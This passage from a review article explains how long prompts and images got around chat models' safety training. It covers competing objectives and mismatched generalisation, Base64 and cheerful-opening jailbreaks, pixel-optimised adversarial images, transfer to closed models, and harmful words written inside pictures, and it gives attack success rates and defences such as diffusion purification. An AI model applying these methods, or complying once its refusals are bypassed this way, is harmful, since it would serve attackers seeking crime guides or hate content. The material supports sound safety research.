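# How long prompts and images got around the safety training of language models

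## Safety training in 2023 and the two inputs added to it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Developers train these models to be useful and, in a stage called safety training, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse.

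Early jailbreaks were mostly short messages typed by hand, often with some role-play. During 2023 and early 2024, developers began letting models accept images and prompts as long as several novels. The models' abilities carried over quickly to these inputs, but their refusals carried over less well, and researchers have since been studying why and trying to fix it.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

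OpenAI and Anthropic withheld much of how they trained ChatGPT and Claude. Meta released its Llama 2 models for anyone to download in July 2023, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described how the company made them.

In pre-training, the first stage, a model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token at every position. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Each prediction depends on all the tokens before it, and the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token is its probability for the whole text. Llama 2 was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, and nearly 90 per cent of the material was English. After this stage, the model can continue text but has no particular tendency to answer questions or decline them.

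Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. People write prompts and good answers to them, and the model trains on producing the answers. The prompts serve only as context, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Meta got better results from 27,540 examples written by its own contractors after setting aside millions from other sources.

Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices Meta trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score $r$. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the basic training loss is

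$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chat model towards the kind that score well. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict and a single score handled them badly.

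Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that nearly all chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the person typing, *assistant* for the model, and often *tool* for the results of a search or a program. Training teaches the model to treat each differently. Text under the user marker can contain anything, including insults, typing errors and harmful requests. Text under the assistant marker is nearly always well behaved, because that is the text training improves. Nothing enforces this learned distinction, since the markers and messages form one long sequence of tokens and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next.

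Safety training uses the same methods on more harmful prompts. Meta's annotators wrote requests that they thought would bring out bad behaviour, varying the topic (crime, hatred, unqualified medical advice) and the style (false premises, misspelling, metaphor, role-play, languages other than English), and then wrote safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta moved entirely to reinforcement learning. When a tester asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the chat model wrote one, while the final version declined.

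Touvron and colleagues kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose, and average helpfulness scores stayed level. However, the training also led to false refusals, in which the model refused harmless requests. These were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent, but much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look alarming, one of which asked for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

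The refusal examples were also very short. Anthropic had released a public set of 43,966 harmlessness comparisons, and Meta used all of it to train its safety reward model. Prompts in that set average 15.7 tokens, roughly a dozen words, in conversations of three turns. Meta's own comparisons, helpfulness and safety together, average 31.4 tokens per prompt, 3.9 turns and just under 800 tokens for the entire exchange. During supervised fine-tuning, Meta filled the model's 4,096-token training sequences by joining separate short examples end to end. The testing before release was in English. None of this looks careless for a model that could take in only about 4,000 tokens, since the training examples resembled what people typed.

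### Windows of a million tokens

The context window is the largest amount of input, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) gives the usual size at the start of 2023 as about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), dated 11 May, announced an increase in Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words, which would take a person five hours or more to read. Anthropic's staff tested the larger window by loading the whole of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed and asking the model what was different. It found the line in 22 seconds.

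By early 2024 the largest public context window held 200,000 tokens. On 15 February, Google (2024) opened a private preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million-token window, enough for more than 700,000 words of text or an hour of video. The standard version had 128,000 tokens. Three months later Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, invited developers to sign up for a two-million-token window.

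After that, context windows more or less stopped growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for a 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million for a model released on 1 September 2026. So nearly all of the increase, about 250-fold, happened within about thirteen months.

A million tokens would hold about 1,250 of Meta's average training conversations. Annotators cannot write many examples of that length, and reading one before judging the answer would take days. Such long examples may have been unnecessary, though, if a model that learns to refuse requests of a dozen words can refuse just as well at the end of a million tokens.

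### How a picture enters a language model

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers it has learned to associate with that token, and does all its later computation on those vectors. Anything that can be converted into vectors of the same length can take a place in the sequence, which is how images were added as an input.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, describes the usual way to turn an image into vectors. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. Each patch is a block of 768 numbers (256 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value), which the encoder multiplies by a learned matrix to get one vector. Further layers let the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of fur can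 also reflect that the fur belongs to a dog. Vo calls the finished vectors visual tokens.

These vectors still have to fit the language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a system called LLaVA that became a common pattern for open models, and their solution was a single matrix. They took an existing image encoder, CLIP, and an existing chat model, Vicuna. If $\mathbf{Z}_v$ stands for the encoder's output, then

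$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\cdot\mathbf{Z}_v$$

gives vectors of exactly the size that Vicuna uses for words. The language model then reads $\mathbf{H}_v$ beside the vectors of the typed question, as if the picture were a run of unusual words.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only $\mathbf{W}$, using 595,000 pictures with captions, until the language model could interpret the projected vectors. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen and trained $\mathbf{W}$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about pictures. GPT-4 wrote those examples from captions and the coordinates of the objects in each photograph, without seeing the images. The set contains 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions, all about everyday scenes such as people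 loading luggage into a car.

Refusals are not one of the categories. Any reluctance LLaVA had to help with harmful requests came from the underlying chat model, which had learned it in safety training that used only text. The second stage then changed that chat model's weights using data that contained almost nothing but helpful answers. Liu and colleagues wanted a capable visual assistant, and by their measures they built one with very little money and effort. Joining an encoder to a finished chat model is cheap because most of the training, including the safety training, has already been done.

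In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) pointed out another difference between text and images. Text can only supply vectors from a fixed vocabulary, while pixel values vary almost continuously, so an image can put the model into states that no typed sentence would reach. This makes it practical to compute an image that defeats refusals.

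### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Long documents and images often come from someone other than the user, which allows a kind of attack that people easily confuse with jailbreaking.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Qi and colleagues trace the word to iPhone owners who broke the manufacturer's restrictions to install what they liked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak of a language model as submitting a modified prompt $P'$ to get an answer to a prompt $P$ that the model would refuse. The user works through an ordinary chat interface and cannot see the model's weights or edit the developer's instructions or the conversation history.

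When an instruction is planted, the user is the victim. Somebody hides a line in a web page, a document or an image, and the model follows it when an innocent person asks for a summary. Security researchers usually call this prompt injection, though writers on jailbreaks sometimes use the phrase more loosely. The hidden instruction need not be one that a model should always refuse. "Forward this file to the following address" is a reasonable request when it comes from the file's owner. Teaching a model to recognise harmful requests therefore does little to prevent prompt injection. The model needs a reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow, which is the purpose of the role markers, especially the tool marker. Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, since a planted instruction can also be harmful, but fixing one may not fix the other.

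### Why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues, then at Berkeley, also proposed the explanation of jailbreaks that most later work starts from. They named two causes.

Competing objectives are goals from a model's training that can conflict. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives a mild example in which a user asks which tools will cut down a stop sign and adds that the reply must open with a cheerful agreement. The request for a cheerful opening is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. It is then unlikely to refuse the question, because in pre-training text a refusal almost never follows an enthusiastic yes.

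Wei and colleagues checked that the effect depended on the wording of the required opening. On 32 harmful prompts taken from the developers' safety tests, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent when asked plainly, 22 per cent when required to begin with the cheerful opening, and 6 per cent when required to begin with just "Hello!". Claude v1.3 answered none in any of these conditions, so the outcome of the conflict differed between models.

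Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training doesn't cover abilities a model gained in pre-training, which uses far more kinds of text. For example, large models learn from the web to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, used to send email attachments. GPT-4 could read a question about the stop sign written in Base64, and answered it. The strongest version of this method got answers to 34 per cent of the 32 harmful prompts from GPT-4 and 38 per cent from Claude v1.3.

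The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent of the encoded prompts, and 91 per cent of its replies were too confused to classify. This was because it could not read the encoding, not because it was designed to be safer. The stronger model's ability to read the encoding made it more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models would fix the problem by themselves, since scale adds abilities that each need their own safety coverage. They also doubted that scale would resolve competing objectives, because that conflict lies in what the training rewards.

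Wei and colleagues' experiments support their explanation only indirectly, because they had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes they proposed as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. The two causes are also hard to separate. Whenever safety training fails on unusual input, one can say either that the model's training to refuse did not extend to that input or that its training to be helpful outweighed it.

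Mismatched generalisation, unlike competing objectives, predicts where refusals are likely to fail. If a model is trained to handle a new kind of input competently but its refusal examples stay the same, refusals should fail more often on that input than on ordinary text. Long prompts and images both fit this description. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that take images, applies both causes to those models unchanged.

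The forecast leaves open how badly refusals should fail, and the evidence from 2023 is mixed. Safety training does generalize beyond its examples. Llama 2-Chat learned to write careful, detailed refusals from a few thousand demonstrations, and its refusals were often better than the ones annotators had written. But this generalization can also stop abruptly. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained against role-play, yet for each of the 32 prompts some other method in their collection worked.

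There is some reason to expect long prompts and images to affect refusals differently. A very long prompt is made of familiar tokens and only their number is new, so refusals learned on short text might mostly hold. Competing objectives still apply, however. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, so the model's tendency to continue a pattern works directly against its refusals. An image is converted into vectors that are new to the model. If refusals depend on recognising particular words, an image may not trigger them, and researchers had begun testing this by the end of summer 2023.

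## 2023: images computed to defeat refusals

The researchers who first tested refusals with images used a method known since about 2013 for fooling image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "lorry". A program adjusts the pixels of a photograph, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The altered picture is called an adversarial image. Drawing on a decade of this work, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) stated that an attacker can almost always construct an input that makes a trained network behave as the attacker chooses.

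No general defence had emerged, and none has since. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading conferences that were later broken by adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes the same cycle as ongoing and attributes it largely to weak testing, such as trying only one kind of small pixel change when a real attacker can combine several. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the network also trains on attacked pictures with their correct labels, but it reduces accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust classifiers on each benchmark were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the median classifier trained without any defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,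 call resistance to tiny pixel changes a "toy" problem that is "largely unsolved to this day".

### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

Networks learn from gradients, which show whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The same calculation also works for every pixel of an input image. Anyone who has the model's weights can therefore work out how to shift all the pixels at once to make a chosen answer slightly more likely, shift them, and repeat. The steps can be small because a pixel one shade brighter is still a valid pixel.

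Text doesn't allow such small steps because its vocabulary is fixed. A program can compute a gradient for a token's vector too, but following it usually leads to a vector that matches no token. The program then has to replace one existing token with another and check whether the change helped.

There are also far more possible pictures than possible sentences of the same length. In MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model that Qi and colleagues attacked, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. Each of a pixel's three colour values has 256 settings, so the number of possible pictures is

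$$256^{3\times 224\times 224}\approx 10^{362{,}507}.$$

Thirty-two words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow at most $10{,}000^{32}=10^{128}$ combinations, which is fewer than the number of possible images. The larger number helps an attacker who can use the gradient to guide the search, because many more images could work. It would only make the search longer for an attacker who had to guess.

### One image fitted to 66 sentences

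In June 2023, Qi and colleagues at Princeton posted an experiment on MiniGPT-4, which joins an image encoder to the language model Vicuna, as the original LLaVA does. Vicuna had learned to decline harmful requests by training on conversations with ChatGPT. MiniGPT-4's language model stays frozen when the encoder is added, unlike LLaVA's, so MiniGPT-4 kept whatever refusals Vicuna had.

Qi and colleagues collected 66 hateful sentences about one gender, one race and the human race as a whole. They then adjusted the pixels of an image to raise the probability that a model assigned to those sentences. None of the sentences was a request, and the group did not optimize the image to make the model obey requests. The idea came from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by learning an input to place before each question, without changing the model's weights. The group expected a small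 sample of harmful text to push the model into a generally harmful mode in the same way.

To test this, they put the finished image before each of 40 written instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each, and read the answers themselves to judge whether the model had complied. They compared an ordinary photograph of a panda, the same photograph with its pixels altered within the tightest limit they tried, an image with no limit on its pixels, and a computed string of text. The table gives the percentage of answers in which MiniGPT-4 complied.

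| Type of request | Ordinary photograph | Slightly altered photograph | Unrestricted image | Computed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The rise in identity attacks is unsurprising given the content of the 66 sentences, although the model also attacked religious groups and disabled people, whom the sentences had not targeted. The results for disinformation and for violence and crime matter more. The sentences contained no instructions for committing crimes, yet with the image the model wrote guides to murder and arson. In a larger automated test, which used 1,225 text openings chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of toxic outputs rose from 34.8 per cent with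 the ordinary photograph to 67.2 per cent with the most effective image.

The group computed the text in the last column to check the claim that pixels are easier to search than text. It was 32 tokens long, the same as the image, and was computed to fit the same 66 sentences. The search took about 12 times as much computation, but the text still fitted the sentences less well than even the slightly altered photograph did. The text weakened refusals on identity attacks and disinformation, but on violence and crime the model complied less often than with no attack. Qi and colleagues noted that nothing in theory guarantees the gap and that better methods of searching over text might narrow it.

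MiniGPT-4's refusals were unreliable even without an attack. It complied with about half of the requests about violence and disinformation when the image was just a picture of a panda. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2-Chat, which had been through all the safety training that Meta described, was a more informative test. It gave toxic outputs on 9.2 per cent of the text openings without an attack and on 52.3 per cent with an image computed for it. Meta's training had greatly lowered the starting rate but did little to stop the attack.

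All the models were open, and the attack needed their weights. This limits the practical danger because, as Rando and colleagues point out, someone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune its refusals away. Qi and colleagues noted that an image still has an advantage over fine-tuning, because once it exists, anyone can copy and use it without special skill. The experimenters assessed harm themselves and with automatic toxicity scorers, which sometimes disagreed with each other. They described the study as a proof of concept.

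### Failed attacks on text

Soon after, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released a study of whether safety training holds up against the worst input an attacker can find. They began with text, testing two existing programs that search for words that make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better program succeeded in up to 84 per cent of attempts against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but in at most 8 per cent against Vicuna.

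That result is good news about Vicuna only if the search programs usually find attacks that exist, so Carlini and colleagues tested the programs on problems known to have a solution. To build these problems, they tried up to a million short strings of tokens in front of a passage and recorded which ones made GPT-2 produce a particular, very unlikely next word. The better program solved 11 per cent of the problems, and 31 per cent when it could change ten times as many tokens. Since it missed most of the known solutions on an easy model, its failure to find any on a harder one is weak evidence that none exist.

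The group got clearer results with images. LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter all produced the chosen toxic phrase every time. Attacking LLaVA took the smallest pixel changes, about a third the size of those required for the next most vulnerable model, which suggests that details of how developers attach the image encoder affect vulnerability.

Carlini and colleagues reached the 100 per cent figure by counting any reply that contained the phrase as a success. Under this rule, one success in the text experiments was a reply in which Vicuna swore and then explained that it was joking. The image attacks therefore prove that an attacker can control what the model writes, but not that the model will give useful help with a crime. When the group asked an attacked model how to get away with murder, it gave poor advice. They thought a more capable model would have given more dangerous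 advice.

Their success with images showed that some input vectors defeat refusals, and they conjectured that a better search might find words that do the same. Within weeks, Zou and others supported the conjecture with strings of text that they had computed on open models and that also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Text nevertheless remained harder to attack by computation than images. In 2025 Rando and colleagues still described automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random, and said that people often found better text attacks than programs did.

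### Cleaning the picture first

The defences developed for classifiers did not carry over well to chat models. Qi and colleagues judged that adversarial training would take too much computation for models of this size. Certification, which proves that no small change to a picture can alter its label, is hard to apply when the output is free text. Both methods also assume that the attacker wants the picture to look normal, but a user trying to jailbreak a chat model has no need for that and can submit something that resembles coloured static.

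The group therefore tried a defence that treats the picture before the model receives it. DiffPure, published in 2022, relies on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones. The defender first adds random noise $\eta$ to the submitted picture $x_0$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where a smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise and less of the original. The diffusion model then removes the noise. The finely adjusted pattern in an adversarial image should drown in the noise, and the diffusion model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like, has no reason to put it back.

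On MiniGPT-4, cleaning worked well against the strongest images. It cut the share of text openings on which the unrestricted image produced toxic outputs from 66.0 per cent to between 31.0 and 33.8 per cent, depending on how much noise the group added. This was slightly below the 34.8 per cent for an ordinary photograph. The slightly altered panda was harder to clean. Its rate fell from 53.6 per cent to 37.5 per cent with the best amount of noise, but only to 48.1 and 49.8 per cent with the other two amounts. The best amount differed from image to image, and a company that receives pictures from strangers would not know which to choose.

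Qi and colleagues did not present cleaning as a solution. They expected that an attacker who knows about the cleaning step might be able to find an image that survives it, and the record of defences for classifiers gives some support to that worry. Cleaning also protects only models that a company runs on its own servers, since anyone running an open model at home can skip the step. They also considered filtering inputs and outputs with a separate model, which has the same limitation.

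Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) observed in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* that cleaning tends to turn the attacker's pattern into something like ordinary random noise, which itself weakens safety. Without any attack, a little noise on the picture raised MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs from 34.8 to 44.1 per cent and those of InternVL2, a newer open model, from 50.5 to 57.2 per cent. Developers had mostly not trained these models on noisy pictures, so part of the weakness may be mismatched generalisation.

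Noisy training data did help. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoders on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, adding noise to most of the pictures. MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs fell to 16.0 per cent on clean pictures and 16.5 per cent on noisy ones, with no loss on a test of general ability. InternVL2 improved less, to 29.9 and 34.5 per cent, and lost some general ability. The group then placed DiffPure in front of the retrained models to turn attacks into noise the models had learned to handle. They reported large reductions in toxic outputs against computed images of several strengths. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) presents a newer cleaning method but leaves testing against jailbreaks to future work.

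### Whether the images work on closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so outsiders can't compute gradients for them. An attacker's best hope is to compute an image on an open model and submit it to a closed one, which is called a transfer attack. There was good reason to expect this to work, because adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and Zou's text strings had transferred from open chat models to commercial ones.

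Qi and colleagues had found some transfer among their three open models. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic outputs from 34.2 to 57.5 per cent on InstructBLIP, which, like MiniGPT-4, contains Vicuna, but only from 9.2 to 17.9 per cent on the LLaVA built on Llama 2-Chat. An image computed on that LLaVA raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8 to 44.8 per cent. These figures are somewhat generous, because the group reported the most effective of several images for each pair of models.

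Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models that differed in their encoders, language models and training data. They computed images to make a model answer harmful requests and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and how useful the answers were. The images always worked on the model they were computed on, and took about the same effort whether or not its language model had been through safety training. They had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the original.

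Schaeffer and colleagues then computed single images against eight models at once, a standard way of improving transfer. Each image defeated all eight about as quickly as an image aimed at one model, but failed on every model outside the group. They suggested that there may be so many possible pictures that the search can defeat each of the eight models in a different way, without finding a weakness common to all of them. If so, the large number of possible pictures that makes a known model easy to attack also makes the resulting image less useful against an unknown one.

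Images did transfer between models that were nearly copies of each other. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that began with identical parts and were then trained on overlapping data. An image computed on one raised the score of the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was made for. When they kept training a single model, an image that had worked on an early version gradually stopped working on later ones. Images did not transfer at all between two models that began with identical parts but went through a different number of training stages.

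The two studies disagree less than their main claims suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues read Qi's result as a rise in toxicity on other models, not a full jailbreak. Wang and colleagues found that plain random noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8 to 44.1 per cent on essentially the same test, nearly as far as the image computed on LLaVA had. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from showing a fragile model any strange picture.

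Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation for the whole pattern. They distinguish attacks on a network's input from attacks on its representation, the list of numbers into which the network converts the input. In their simplest case, a network first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and then reads off a result with a fixed list of weights $w$:

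$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

A second network can compute exactly the same result from a rotated representation, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, if it reads it with the correspondingly rotated weights $Q^{T}w$. Since the two networks agree on every input, any change to the input harms both equally. A change $\delta$ made directly to the representation is different. It shifts the first network's result by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, and for a random rotation these have almost nothing to do with each other. The strongest attack on the first network pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time, and on average the size of its effect is only about

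$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of the original, where $H$ is the length of the representation. For a length of 4,096, that is a little over 1 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture behaves like the second kind of attack. In a model such as LLaVA, the language model reads text as its input, but a picture arrives as vectors from a projector that each developer trains separately. These vectors were dissimilar in every pair of models the group compared. Text attacks did transfer among 16 of these vision-language models, although the success rate on a new model ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The strongest support came from an experiment without the projector, in which an attack computed directly on the vectors that enter the language model transferred to other models.

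The argument depends on what counts as the model. The complete system takes pixels as input, and the group's own proof would predict perfect transfer between two complete systems that responded to every picture in the same way. So the failure to transfer means that the systems respond differently to strange pictures, and the separately trained projectors are a plausible reason. Gupta and colleagues studied only models made by attaching an encoder to a finished language model. Some developers train one network on text and images together from the start. The evidence on those models was thinner, although Rando and others had failed to find transfer between them in 2024. Gupta and colleagues also noted that the protection might not last. Some researchers think that large models develop more similar representations as they grow, and if so, images could begin to transfer more easily.

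Schaeffer and colleagues had stressed that they were not claiming that transfer was impossible, and later tests showed that it sometimes works. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images computed on an open model got three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer an average of 17 to 35 per cent of harmful requests, against 6 to 12 per cent for an earlier method. On Gemini, the rate ranged from 11 to 59 per cent depending on which set of requests the test used. Transfer to closed models is still much less reliable than an attack on a model whose weights are public.

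Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that developers often reuse published image encoders, which inherit the weaknesses of the classifiers and other vision networks they came from. An attacker may therefore know a model's encoder well and know nothing about its language model. Of the 65 studies they tabulated, 58 used images or video, 36 assumed an attacker who could only send inputs and read the replies, and 16 assumed full access. An attacker who can only send inputs and read replies can also write the harmful request inside the picture, which requires no gradients.

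## 2023–2024: readable pictures and the first repairs

By late 2023 many vision-language models could read a street sign and name the objects in a photograph. This allowed a jailbreak that was far simpler than computing an image's pixels and required no access to the model's weights. A model that refused a typed request would often answer it when an ordinary picture supplied part of the meaning, either as written words or as an image of the thing in question. Computed images had mostly failed on models other than the one they were made for, but a readable picture only requires a model that can read, and most of these models can.

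### How often a picture changed the answer

Two groups published systematic measurements in November 2023. For one of them, *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write questions in 13 areas that OpenAI and Meta restrict in their usage policies, such as fraud, hate speech and health advice. They dropped near-duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680. For each question they made three pictures: a generated photograph of its key subject, the subject's name in writing, and a combination of the two. They paired each picture with typed text that referred to it instead of naming the subject, which gave 5,040 pairs.

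The group tested 12 open models and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Three engineers had compared GPT-4's judgements with their own and found them about as good. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The table gives this rate, in per cent, for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA that also contains Vicuna. The last two rows are simple averages over areas.

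| Area | Typed question only | Generated photograph | Written words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3 | 22.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| Fraud | 9.2 | 20.1 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Physical harm | 13.2 | 20.1 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Hate speech | 3.8 | 16.6 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| Economic harm | 3.0 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Average of the eight harmful areas | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Average of the five areas of politics and professional advice | 88.4 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

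Over all 13 areas, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 41 per cent for typed questions to 72 per cent with the combined picture. The rise was larger in the eight areas where the requests were plainly harmful, from about one in nine to more than half. In the other five areas, which covered politics and professional advice, the test counted a reply as unsafe if it offered a political opinion, or gave legal, financial or health advice without a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 did this nearly every time without any picture, so the rate could hardly rise.

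Written words had a much larger effect than photographs. The generated photograph lowered the rate by 6 to 10 percentage points for malware, pornography and political lobbying. Some subjects may be hard to convey in a photograph, in which case the model would lose track of the request.

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, found a similar gap when they put 500 questions on ten topics to six open models. On average the models answered 44.8 per cent of the questions when they were typed out and 82.5 per cent when the harmful words were in a picture. People read all of the roughly 66,000 replies. The group counted a question as answered if any of five tries succeeded, which inflates the rates. On a sample of 50 questions, though, the larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 82 per cent on a single try.

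Some models had low rates of harmful answers because they were incompetent. CogVLM, one of the six, answered only 8.2 per cent of typed questions, but it usually replied to harmful ones that the image contained no such information. When the words were in a picture, it answered 87.0 per cent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues met the same problem and began counting explicit refusals separately. They found that LLaVA-1.5 seldom refused anything. Another model, IDEFICS, was safe because its replies had nothing to do with the question. None of the models they compared had both few harmful answers and many refusals. Improving only the reading ability of a model that was safe through incompetence would therefore probably make it less safe, much as GPT-4's ability to read Base64 had made it easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

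Later researchers criticised these early tests. *SafeBench* (2024) questioned the quality of existing benchmarks' questions and the reliability of their grading, and replaced the single judge with several models that deliberate together. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, objected that earlier benchmarks reduced safety to one measure and recorded too little about the intent behind each request. These criticisms cast doubt on the exact percentages but less on the main result, because several models showed a gap of 40 points or more whether GPT-4 or people did the grading.

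### Refusals that had never involved a picture

The first explanation is the training data. Most developers had followed LLaVA's pattern and trained the joined model on harmless picture questions, so the data contained many pictures followed by helpful answers and almost none followed by a refusal.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues got this idea from a small experiment with 300 harmful questions. They showed LLaVA-1.5 each question with either a related picture from a web search or an unrelated one from LLaVA's training data. With unrelated pictures, it answered 5.1 per cent of the questions about illegal activity and 2.3 per cent of those about hate speech. Related pictures raised the rates sharply. They proposed that a related picture activates the part of the model that learned from picture questions, without any safety training, while with an unrelated picture the language model still refuses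 as it was trained to.

They didn't look inside the model to check this, and their benchmark couldn't settle it either. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) point out that *MM-SafetyBench* pairs each question with pictures that differ in content, origin and amount of detail, so it can't distinguish the effect of a picture related to the question from that of any harmful scene. In their own tests on five newer models, an unrelated harmless picture led to few harmful answers on most of them, as in 2023. Swapping the harmful scenes between questions lowered the attack's success rate by about 12 percentage points on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and had no clear effect on the others. How closely the picture relates to the question seems to matter somewhat, but the evidence comes from a single model.

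To look for the cause, Gong and colleagues compared the vectors that models compute from harmful questions with those from harmless questions on the same topics. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the two sets of vectors formed separate groups for typed questions but overlapped for questions written in a picture. This fits the idea that the models could read the words without treating them as something to refuse. The evidence is only suggestive, because the group judged the separation from two-dimensional plots of much longer vectors, and in CogVLM the two sets overlapped even for typed questions.

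The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2-Chat gives a cleaner test because MiniGPT-4 keeps its language model frozen, which left Meta's refusal training intact. On the seven topics where that training worked best, the model answered 5.1 per cent of typed questions but 76.9 per cent of questions written in a picture.

### Picture training also weakened refusals of text

Most developers did not freeze the language model's weights. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affected refusals. The researchers gave the same text-only questions to a language model and to the vision-language model made from it. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrases from a list of standard refusals.

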